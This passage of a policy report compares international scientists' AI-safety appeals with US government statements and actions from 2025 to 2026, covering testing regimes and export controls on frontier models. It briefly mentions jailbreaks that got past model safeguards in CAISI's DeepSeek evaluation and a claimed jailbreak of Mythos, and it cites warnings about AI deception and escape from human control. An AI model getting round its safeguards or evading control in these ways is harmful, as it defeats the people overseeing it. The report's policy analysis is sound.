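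3. **Access controls.** Trusted defenders should get early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities so that they can repair weaknesses first. Developers should check the identity of users of the most capable models, and only vetted researchers should have access to the riskiest biological capabilities and data.
4. **Sharing threat information across borders.** Governments should work with industry to exchange signs of AI-enabled attacks, and the leading AI countries should have arrangements for doing so with each other.
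5. **Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis.** Companies that make genetic material to order should have to check for dangerous sequences, under rules that governments coordinate internationally.
6. **Joint responsibility.** The leading AI countries, "the US and China in particular", should take special responsibility for coordination.

The statement also asks governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, to fund defences against biological attacks, and to help keep the most worrying pathogen data out of AI training. It recommends filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which developers can't recall once they are public.

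The London text leaves out much of what was in the Beijing red lines of 2024. It contains no ban on a type of AI system and no new international body, and it mentions loss of control only as a later danger for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. A country could meet most of its demands alone and would have reason to do so even if its rival did nothing. The US and Chinese governments could both want to stop a criminal gang from shutting down a hospital while still competing to build better models.

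This makes the London demands more likely to fall within both governments' win-sets. It also makes them weaker evidence of agreement on limiting AI itself, because a government could accept every demand and still oppose all such limits.

The second demand is the least clear. A "legal compact" could mean a treaty, a national law or a contract between a government and its AI companies. An American official who would never support a treaty might be happy with a contract. The signers may have chosen a vague phrase because they did not agree on a more precise one, or because they wanted to leave the choice to governments.

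The English and Chinese texts also differ in places. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which looks like a translation error. A difference in the definition of "non-state actors" could matter more. The English covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese covers those acting without a government's authorisation. A private contractor who hacks on a state's behalf would seem to fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. American prosecutors have charged employees of a private Chinese company with that kind of hacking, so diplomats would have to resolve a difference that the scientists could leave open.

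### Three wider appeals

IDAIS statements come from small meetings. Since September 2025, signatories of three larger appeals have asked governments for limits on AI or for the means to impose them. The signature counts for the first two come from the organisers, in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* and the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters. Tegmark heads the institute, which is a non-profit. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives the third appeal's count at launch, and Willison (2026) gives the count five days later.

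| Appeal | Launch | Size | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | About 134,000 signatures | No development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
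| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | 1,134 AI company staff at launch; 1,324 by 2 August | US support for an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development |

The lengths of the lists mostly reflect who was eligible to sign. The red lines campaign wanted people "of significant standing or achievement" and reviewed each name before publishing it. Members of the public could sign the superintelligence statement, while only staff of companies building frontier AI could sign the staff statement. The superintelligence statement has roughly a hundred times as many names as the staff statement, but it isn't proportionally better evidence of what any government will do.

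Organisers launched the red lines call during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Its signers include 15 Nobel or Turing laureates and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Its Chinese supporters include Yao, Zhang and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Emanuel Adler, the political scientist who credited American experts with the thinking behind the ABM Treaty, also signed.

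The call has far more politicians than the IDAIS statements do, but most of them are European. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, signed, as did a vice president of Italy's Chamber of Deputies and two members of Britain's House of Lords. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists a Swedish member of parliament and a board member of Italy's data protection authority. Scott Wiener was the only American in public office among the signers the campaign features most prominently. He was then a California state senator and wrote the state's AI safety legislation, but his office gave him no power over American foreign policy.

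The Global Call for AI Red Lines states that the agreement should be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but does not specify the red lines. The organisers offer examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but say that the campaign does not endorse any specific line and that scientists and diplomats should work out the details. Two signatories could therefore disagree about every proposed prohibition. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

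**The superintelligence statement.** Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement's launch to 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute sought signatories from well outside AI research, and Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and an adviser to the Pope signed alongside Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

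This is the strongest demand of the three, but the people behind it disagree about whether it is a ban. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Tegmark as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence, and Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The difference matters because a government might accept safety requirements that it would never accept if they were called a ban. The statement also leaves open who would decide whether the scientific consensus was broad enough, and whether one country should stop if others carried on.

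**The staff statement.** Pacing the Frontier appeared on 28 July 2026 and is the only one of the three addressed specifically to the US government. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that it asks Washington to back joint work with other countries on tools, both technical and political, for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. The signers worried that this would speed up progress while competition kept companies from slowing down. Reuters reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

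A request for tools is much weaker than a request to use them. For example, an official could agree to fund research on ways to check what happens in a rival's data centres and still want American companies to go as fast as possible. The signers also aren't asking their own employers to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they accept this would put any single lab at too great a disadvantage.

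This statement is unusual for the rank of its signers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they include senior executives such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Amodei was absent from the early list for the superintelligence statement. According to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*, so were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

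People with more power probably tend to sign milder demands, but Pachocki had already signed the red lines call, and nine months of rapid progress in AI may have changed some minds between October and July. Executives also have commercial reasons to want rules that bind their competitors. Their signatures are good evidence that the leading companies would accept some international coordination. That could make it easier to win support for a deal in Washington, since companies are among the domestic groups that might otherwise block it.

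### Former American officials

The superintelligence statement has the most prominent former US officials among its signatories. Mike Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, and Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser. CyberScoop also lists Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Trump's first White House. Jon Wolfsthal worked on the National Security Council under Obama. Hardin gives Wolfsthal's old titles without "former", so a foreign reader of the press release could easily mistake him for a serving official.

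Former officials no longer have the mandate that came with their posts. Mullen can now sign without anyone's permission, and nobody in government has to honour what he signs. People are often free to join such appeals because they have left office. By October 2025, all four had been out of those posts for at least eight years, so they left before OpenAI released its first GPT model. Their former posts are therefore weak evidence of the government's current view of superintelligence.

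Their signatures could still have some predictive value. Mullen and Rice know how national security officials weigh risks, and may be able to judge which arguments would persuade them. Bannon's signature may be the most informative of the four. Few people would expect a nationalist ally of Trump to sign alongside Rice, so his support suggests that some of Trump's voters could accept limits on AI. Putnam's theory suggests that this kind of domestic division can make an agreement possible. But Bannon held no office, and Sacks, who did, did not sign.

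### Invitations, refusals and private conversations

Signature lists don't include the people who refused. In the illustrative calculation above, a refusal by a sympathetic expert changed the estimate much more than a signature did, so the missing names could be the most useful evidence. Sacks's absence from the superintelligence statement is hard to interpret, though, because he may have declined to sign or the organisers may never have asked him.

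For example, IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent people who attended the Shanghai meeting, but he is not on the list of signers, although two research scientists from his laboratory are. He may have disagreed with the text, found signing awkward because of his position, or left early.

Organisers also have reasons to keep invitations private. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Bannon and Rice signed too. It followed a meeting whose participants could not reveal who else attended. According to The Verge, those who agreed to discuss the meeting said Tegmark had invited them. Without the guest list, outsiders can't tell whether nearly everyone asked agreed or Tegmark had to approach hundreds of people to find a few dozen willing ones.

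The lists also don't record what signers say to officials in private. The day after Pacing the Frontier appeared, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording, according to Axios. His remark about the wording makes the petition look less like a spontaneous appeal by employees and more like something at least one company wanted. His remark about the White House shows that the idea had reached officials there by another route, though he did not say how they had answered.

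## Official language in Washington, January 2025 to August 2026

Since January 2025 the White House has presented AI policy as a contest that the United States must win and has treated safety rules mainly as a burden. This framing appears in executive orders, speeches and statements to the UN, and it conflicts with much of what the scientists ask for.

How much Washington's official language conflicts with scientists' safety statements depends on what officials reject. They could object to the word "safety", binding rules for companies, international bodies with power over AI, or the claim that AI poses severe risks at all. An official who believes that AI could help terrorists make a pathogen may still want voluntary testing and no UN involvement. Scientists could seek an agreement with that official, but they would have little to discuss with one who thinks AI poses no severe risks.

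Governments separate these points. At a Security Council meeting in September 2025, Russia's representative doubted that AI in general was the Council's business but warned that a reckless AI race could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future" (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, meeting transcript).

### Trump's first weeks

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI risks on the day he took office, but he did not revoke everything Biden had done on AI, as the American Institute of Physics pointed out (AIP 2025). Biden's order on building data centres and other AI infrastructure, signed six days before Trump took office, remained in force until July 2025, according to a note in the US Code that Counsel Stack reproduces.

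Three days into his term, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", with the stated purposes of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also wanted AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a phrase that became important later.

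Trump's order contains no argument about whether AI is dangerous. The word "safe" appears only where the order cites the title of Biden's, and there is no mention of China or any international body. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. On paper, a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon might have passed that review, since national security was one of the three purposes. The text therefore supports only one of the four rejections, the rejection of binding rules, and mostly of Biden's rules.

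Less than three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance went further, telling the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*). He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

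Two other passages in the speech got less attention. Near the end, Vance said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He had just compared AI to a sword of the Marquis de Lafayette's, useful in the right hands and dangerous in the wrong ones. He also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it. He was arguing about priorities and the amount of regulation, and didn't deny that AI could do harm or that countries might regulate it together.

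The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic commentary from a Washington think tank, called the speech a rejection of "European-style" precautionary regulation. That seems a fair description of the speech's main target. But the US also declined to sign the summit's final statement, so a foreign official encouraged by Vance's remark about international regimes would have seen little come of it.

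### Taking "safety" out of the names

In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the AI Safety Institute, removed the phrase "AI safety" from its cooperation agreement with outside researchers. The wording of such an agreement may matter more than an office's name, because researchers have to accept the agreement's terms to keep working with the government. Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the president's drive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

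On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". That evening, according to the Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he said people would go to CAISI "voluntarily" for analysis and standards.

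Under the same statement, CAISI was to evaluate AI for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by Harvard's Kennedy School, found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because he promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to free innovators from them. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took the hopeful view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

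The word "demonstrable" probably matters more than the new name. Scientists can already measure how well a model finds software flaws or explains how to make a toxin. Nobody can yet demonstrate an AI system permanently escaping human control, and Lutnick did not include loss of control in his examples. But he introduced those examples with "such as", which leaves the list open, and the Shanghai signers would say that researchers have already demonstrated deception. Lutnick rejected binding rules and the word "safety", and he narrowed the risks he would discuss without saying that the others were unreal.

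In May 2026, NIST removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group that began with more than 280 organisations. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The consortium's new priorities were measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. FedScoop described this as "continuing the trend away from safety". But NIST restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security at the same time, so the official language again changed more than the list of dangers.

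### The Action Plan and the United Nations

Executive Order 14179 had called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. In the plan's section on diplomacy, the administration backed "likeminded nations working together" on AI, but complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies (quoted in Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). One of the plan's recommended actions was to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. This was a complaint about how the bodies behaved more than a refusal to deal with them, since a government that wants to counter a rival's influence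 in a body has some reason to remain in it.

The plan also contains the passages closest to the scientists' concerns. It warns that the most powerful AI systems, called frontier models, may soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It recommends that the government test frontier models for these dangers. It also calls for research on how such models work and how to control them, on the grounds that their own developers understand them poorly. Nine months later, the London signers asked the leading AI countries for national testing capacity, which the American government had already agreed to on paper.

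In September Trump raised a related danger at the UN. He told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify countries' compliance. The proposal did not subject AI itself to inspection, so it was not a concession to the red lines campaign. But Trump was offering international verification of a ban on dangerous technology, and he said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part, so it is hard to argue that his administration opposes such arrangements on principle.

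The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally, Axios reported. He named "so-called existential risk" as one of three "ideological fixations" that endangered progress, along with social equity and "climate catastrophism".

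This is the closest any of the administration's main statements in this period came to denying severe risk. CSIS read it as scepticism about large-scale risks that would justify international rules. However, Kratsios did say that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence" and have destabilising effects. He seems to have dismissed the risk of human extinction, or at least the people who talk about it, while accepting that AI could make war more likely.

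Shortly before, Bengio had told the same Council meeting that AI might come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that governments should plan for this even if it was unlikely. Kratsios thanked him for the briefing and then dismissed the concern. The Council had invited Bengio as an expert, while Kratsios spoke with the authority of the president and could commit the United States.

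Another expert, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, spoke about smaller AI models, neglected languages and public infrastructure, and didn't mention loss of control. Her position differed from both Bengio's and the White House's, so it would have misled a diplomat who took it as a guide to American policy.

American diplomats repeated Kratsios's line in the UN committee that handles disarmament. They called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. They then warned of state-sponsored cyberattacks on energy, communications and health care, a danger much like the one the London scientists would later choose for their statement.

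### Delhi and the order of June 2026

In December 2025, Trump targeted state AI laws rather than foreign rules. In the White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he promised American "dominance across many domains" and described Biden's 2023 order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

Kratsios led the American delegation to the next AI summit, in Delhi in February 2026. He spoke on the 20th, before the leaders' statement was due, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he again "totally" rejected global governance of AI and complained that the UN's talks on it had an "atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" would entrench the biggest companies and shut developing countries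 out of the AI economy.

"Speculative", like Lutnick's "demonstrable", sorts risks by how much evidence exists, and both words leave out the risks that worry Bengio most. Yet Kratsios also told the Delhi audience that policies to protect the public interest were "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI". He wanted rules for particular sectors and uses, and a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. So he opposed broad binding rules for AI in general, but not all binding rules.

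The tone changed somewhat on June 1, 2026, when Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on "real-world harms". According to Nextgov, his examples were cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and he said officials had not decided how to proceed. The scientists' London statement called for coordination on the same subject, but between the US and China, whereas Nextgov describes the administration's discussions as conversations with allies.

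Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the next day. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he repeated the phrase "global AI dominance" but acknowledged that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". The order has three provisions that resemble demands in the London statement of April:

- **A threshold.** The director of the National Security Agency decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests.
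- **Access before release.** Developers can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- **Early use by defenders.** The government and developers choose partners who get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and Trump specified that the section doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The London signers wanted the same method made mandatory through a "legal compact". The word "safety" doesn't appear in the order.

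The scientists may not have influenced the order, even though it came less than two months after their meeting. It does not mention them, and officials who watched AI systems get better at hacking could have arrived at the same provisions on their own. Still, the similarity suggests that American signatures better predict Washington's later policy when the demand concerns attacks on American computer networks than when it concerns limits on AI itself.

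### What the texts reject

| Text | The word "safety" | Binding rules | International bodies | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Not used | Rejects Biden's | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Rejects as the main theme | Rejects "excessive" ones | Wants friendlier regimes | Accepts that AI can be dangerous |
| Lutnick on CAISI, June 2025 | Removes from the name | Rejects | Opposes foreign regulation | Accepts "demonstrable" risks |
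| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No explicit rejection | Rejects burdensome ones | Critical, but open to like-minded states | Accepts cyber and weapons risks |
| Kratsios at the UN, September 2025 | Not used | Rejects broad ones | Rejects control of AI | Dismisses existential risk |
| Kratsios in Delhi, February 2026 | Rejects as the main theme | Accepts sector rules | Rejects control of AI | Dismisses "speculative" risks |
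| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Not used | Rules out licensing | Not mentioned | Accepts cyber risks |

The seven texts are most consistent in opposing general rules for AI companies. Opposition to international bodies hardened during 2025. Vance asked for better regimes, but Kratsios later rejected such bodies entirely. None of the texts denies that AI could cause serious harm, and four name or imply particular dangers. Kratsios, who twice dismissed a class of severe risk, was the only one to do so.

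Silence about loss of control is weak evidence of what officials believe, since they may doubt the risk or may think it real but politically awkward. Some of the scientists' statements conflict with the American position more than others. The Shanghai demand for global red lines and a coordinating international body is almost directly opposed to it. Much of the London statement is compatible with it, except for the insistence on legal obligation and the hope of joint leadership with China.

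### The administration's reasons and the scientists' replies

Officials cite competition most often as their reason. In Delhi, Kratsios described the Action Plan as a strategy for "winning the AI race". Vance promised in Paris that the most powerful AI systems would be American and built with American chips, and he warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian regimes. The argument is that if safety rules slow American companies and China ignores such rules, the world will get the same dangerous AI with a worse government in charge of it.

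The scientists mostly agree that one country shouldn't have to stop alone. Bengio told the Security Council that countries may not trust each other, so any agreement has to be verifiable, "just like we did for nuclear", and that people were already working on software and hardware to check compliance. Verification is a good answer to fears of cheating only once these tools work. Until then, an official who distrusts Beijing can reasonably refuse limits, but would also have a strong reason to pay for the tools, which is all the Pacing the Frontier signers asked of Washington.

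Others deny that safety work is much of a handicap in the AI race. When the AI Safety Institute faced cuts in February 2025, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". That seems right for an institute that tested models by agreement and could not block a release. The argument is weaker for mandatory testing, which might delay a release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic refused to choose between safety and the race. In a statement quoted by Adamson and Madhani for the Associated Press, he called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and listed both AI's risks and the need for democracies to keep the lead.

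Vance and Kratsios also opposed early regulation for reasons unrelated to China. Vance argued that rules would deter innovators from taking risks, and pointed to small firms that had blocked European users because they could not afford to comply with EU privacy law. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, whose potential, in his view, the world left unrealised for decades out of fear. If he is right about nuclear power, governments may take a generation to loosen a rule that proves too strict, which weakens a common argument for caution, that they can always loosen such rules later.

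Bengio replied that some AI failures could not be corrected. He said that scientists still don't know how to design AI that will reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people, while capabilities keep growing. The disagreement is therefore partly about probability. Delaying each new model by a month looks wasteful if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, but worthwhile if it is one in a hundred. Kratsios never gave a figure for that chance, and Bengio didn't give the Council one, so neither speech could have persuaded a listener who shared the other speaker's assumptions.

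Sovereignty is the administration's main argument against international bodies. Kratsios said in Delhi that AI governance "must be local", because it has to serve particular people, and that joining global efforts was either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination. Bengio instead warned governments against ceding "our collective human and national sovereignty" to AI companies or their models, and said that the threat crossed national borders.

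These two uses of the word conflict less than they seem to. A treaty between two governments binds each only to what it has agreed to, and Kratsios told the Security Council that progress depended partly on the "cooperation of statesmen". His objection applies most strongly to a permanent body that could bind the US without its consent, and only weakly to a narrow deal with Beijing signed by both presidents. Even that deal would limit American sovereignty somewhat, since verification might mean letting foreign inspectors or their instruments into American data centres.

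Officials also suspect that "safety" is a cover for censorship. In Paris, Vance attacked European rules for policing "so-called misinformation". Later in the speech, turning to ideological bias, he mocked AI image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against what he called "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order required companies selling AI to the government to remove "ideological agendas", and that it described diversity policies and similar ideas as "an existential threat to reliable AI". The administration was apparently willing to impose binding conditions on AI when the subject was politics.

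The main demands in the Shanghai and London statements concern deception, hacking and pathogens, not chatbots' political opinions. A sceptical official could still suspect censorship, because Bengio also told the Security Council that disinformation and deepfakes are among AI's dangers, and the London signers want developers to filter hazardous biology out of some training data. Objecting to that filtering would be odd, though, since the administration itself lists biosecurity among the risks to test for.

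Finally, Vance said in Paris that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule benefits the public or the incumbent. Economists have long made this point about regulation, and Altman's admission that OpenAI helped to word the Pacing the Frontier petition gives it some support. Bengio shares the underlying worry. He put the concentration of power in a few companies or countries first among the three risks he described to the Council. Choi wanted governments to address this concentration by funding shared data and computing power, which would help small developers without loosening safety rules for large ones.

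The June 2026 order offers a small test of Vance's theory. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The Washington Times (2026) lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents and OpenAI among the supporters, and says the final version shortened the government's review period to 30 days. Industry reportedly worried about product delays and trouble sharing models with allied governments that run their own safety tests. Large companies were on both sides, and those that wanted less oversight got much of what they asked for.

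## What US agencies do about the risks the scientists name

US agencies do more about the risks in the scientists' statements than the White House's language suggests. They test new models for dangerous abilities, and in June 2026 the administration restricted access to two American companies' strongest models. But most of this work is about hacking. Agencies do less about biological misuse, and almost none of their work on frontier AI is based on a new law or involves China.

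The London statement of April 2026 is the best one to compare with federal practice because it mostly lists tasks for governments.

### Testing models before release

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluates frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists agreements with five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, under Biden. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, after the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the centre's name.

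CAISI also tests Chinese models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The London signers want this sort of measurement, but it also helped the administration argue that foreign customers should buy American AI.

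Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a second channel for government access to the labs, through the National Security Agency (NSA). Tanner and colleagues point out that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consultative role in the new process, and that the order doesn't make clear whether this process will connect to CAISI's testing. The order also doesn't specify what officials should test for during their 30 days of early access.

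Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, which directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Tanner and colleagues, writing for Brookings, describe the two documents together as "voluntary, security-focused, adoption-first". That description fits the texts well, but "voluntary" poorly describes what happened to Anthropic later that month.

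Outsiders can't judge how good the NSA's process is. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September 2026. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

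Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. The reason for keeping the start date secret is less clear. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. Nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. The federation suggests bringing in research centres that already do classified work for the Defense Department and take no money from AI developers. This would add time and cost, but it would keep the tests secret.

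### Holding back models in June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the controls applied everywhere outside the US and to all foreign persons inside it. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release.

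An export control doesn't formally stop Americans from using a model. But CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* points out that cutting off all foreigners is hard to enforce. Anthropic ended up withdrawing both models entirely, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026).

The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners, according to a source cited in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but argued that the arrangement should not become normal, partly because it kept the model from people who defend computer networks, the group the London signers wanted to get models first.

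The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The administration did part of what the London signers had asked for when it held back models it thought dangerous until somebody had dealt with the danger. But the signers wanted legally binding thresholds, agreed in advance, whereas Lutnick acted after a rival company's claim, under rules meant for exports. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed" and says it had even less process than the voluntary framework. R Street generally opposes AI regulation and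 had welcomed Vance's Paris speech, but a supporter of regulation could make the same complaint.

These events also show that officials' views can change quickly. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that Trump officials spent months dismissing national security risks from AI before a "remarkable shift" in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. That is a little harsh, since the Action Plan of July 2025 had named such risks, but officials had done little to restrict models before April. Haas expected leaders to seek expert advice after a shock, and Mythos seems to have been one. The London scientists met in the same month, so their statement could have contributed to the shift, but Mythos is a simpler explanation.

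### Cyber defence with allies

On 22 June 2026, cybersecurity officials from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that frontier AI would transform cyber risk within months rather than years. *The Five Eyes AI Shift in Cyber Risk Statement* (2026), an analysis by IOActive, a security company that sells related services, names two US officials among the signers. They are Nick Andersen of CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks and infrastructure, and David Imbordino of the NSA.

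These two Americans signed as official representatives of their agencies, unlike the professors who signed the London statement. Their forecast is at least as urgent as the scientists' one-year forecast. The American scientists and the responsible American agencies clearly agree on the danger of AI-enabled hacking.

The Five Eyes agencies and the London scientists agree less about the remedy. In their statement, the agencies ask organisations to reduce the number of systems open to attack, install security updates faster, deal with outdated systems, control access better and prepare for breaches. IOActive says the statement is aimed mainly at company boards and introduces no new technical obligations. The London scientists ask for much of the same but also want governments to control the AI models themselves.

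The agencies may also have different attackers in mind than the London signers, who want Washington and Beijing to coordinate against attackers with no government behind them. Five days before the joint warning, Richard Horne, who signed it as head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that about 75 percent of the incidents his centre had managed in British critical infrastructure over the past year probably had links to hostile states. He named China as one of those states. An official who regards Beijing as a leading attacker will want to know how Beijing would use the information.

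Even cooperation with allies has limits. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

### Biological misuse

In 2026 the administration says less about biological misuse than about hacking, although CAISI's mandate includes biosecurity. Under the June order, a model needs special handling only if it has advanced cyber capabilities, so one that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not need it. The London signers proposed tiered oversight for biological capabilities, modelled on laboratory safety levels, with early access for the authorities.

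They also called mandatory screening of DNA orders "an immediate priority". In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework under which federally funded researchers had to buy from companies that screen. In an order on biological research of 5 May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan recommended an enforceable requirement for institutions that receive federal research money, instead of relying on companies' own assurances.

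The Action Plan matches the scientists' position on the danger and on enforcement. But a rule attached to research grants doesn't cover customers who buy DNA with their own money, and they are probably the most worrying ones. Full adoption of the plan would therefore still fall short of the "comprehensive and mandatory" screening the signers want. These federal documents date from 2025, and a later rule or law could have narrowed the gap. In April 2026 the London signers still described screening and other biological defences as "nascent and unevenly deployed", in the text that Tsinghua AIR published.

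### The London demands one by one

| London demand | Verdict | Reason | Dated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect critical systems and invest in long-term resilience | Partly met | Trump ordered faster defence of federal networks and better tools for rural hospitals and local utilities, but provided no new money | White House, 2 June 2026 |
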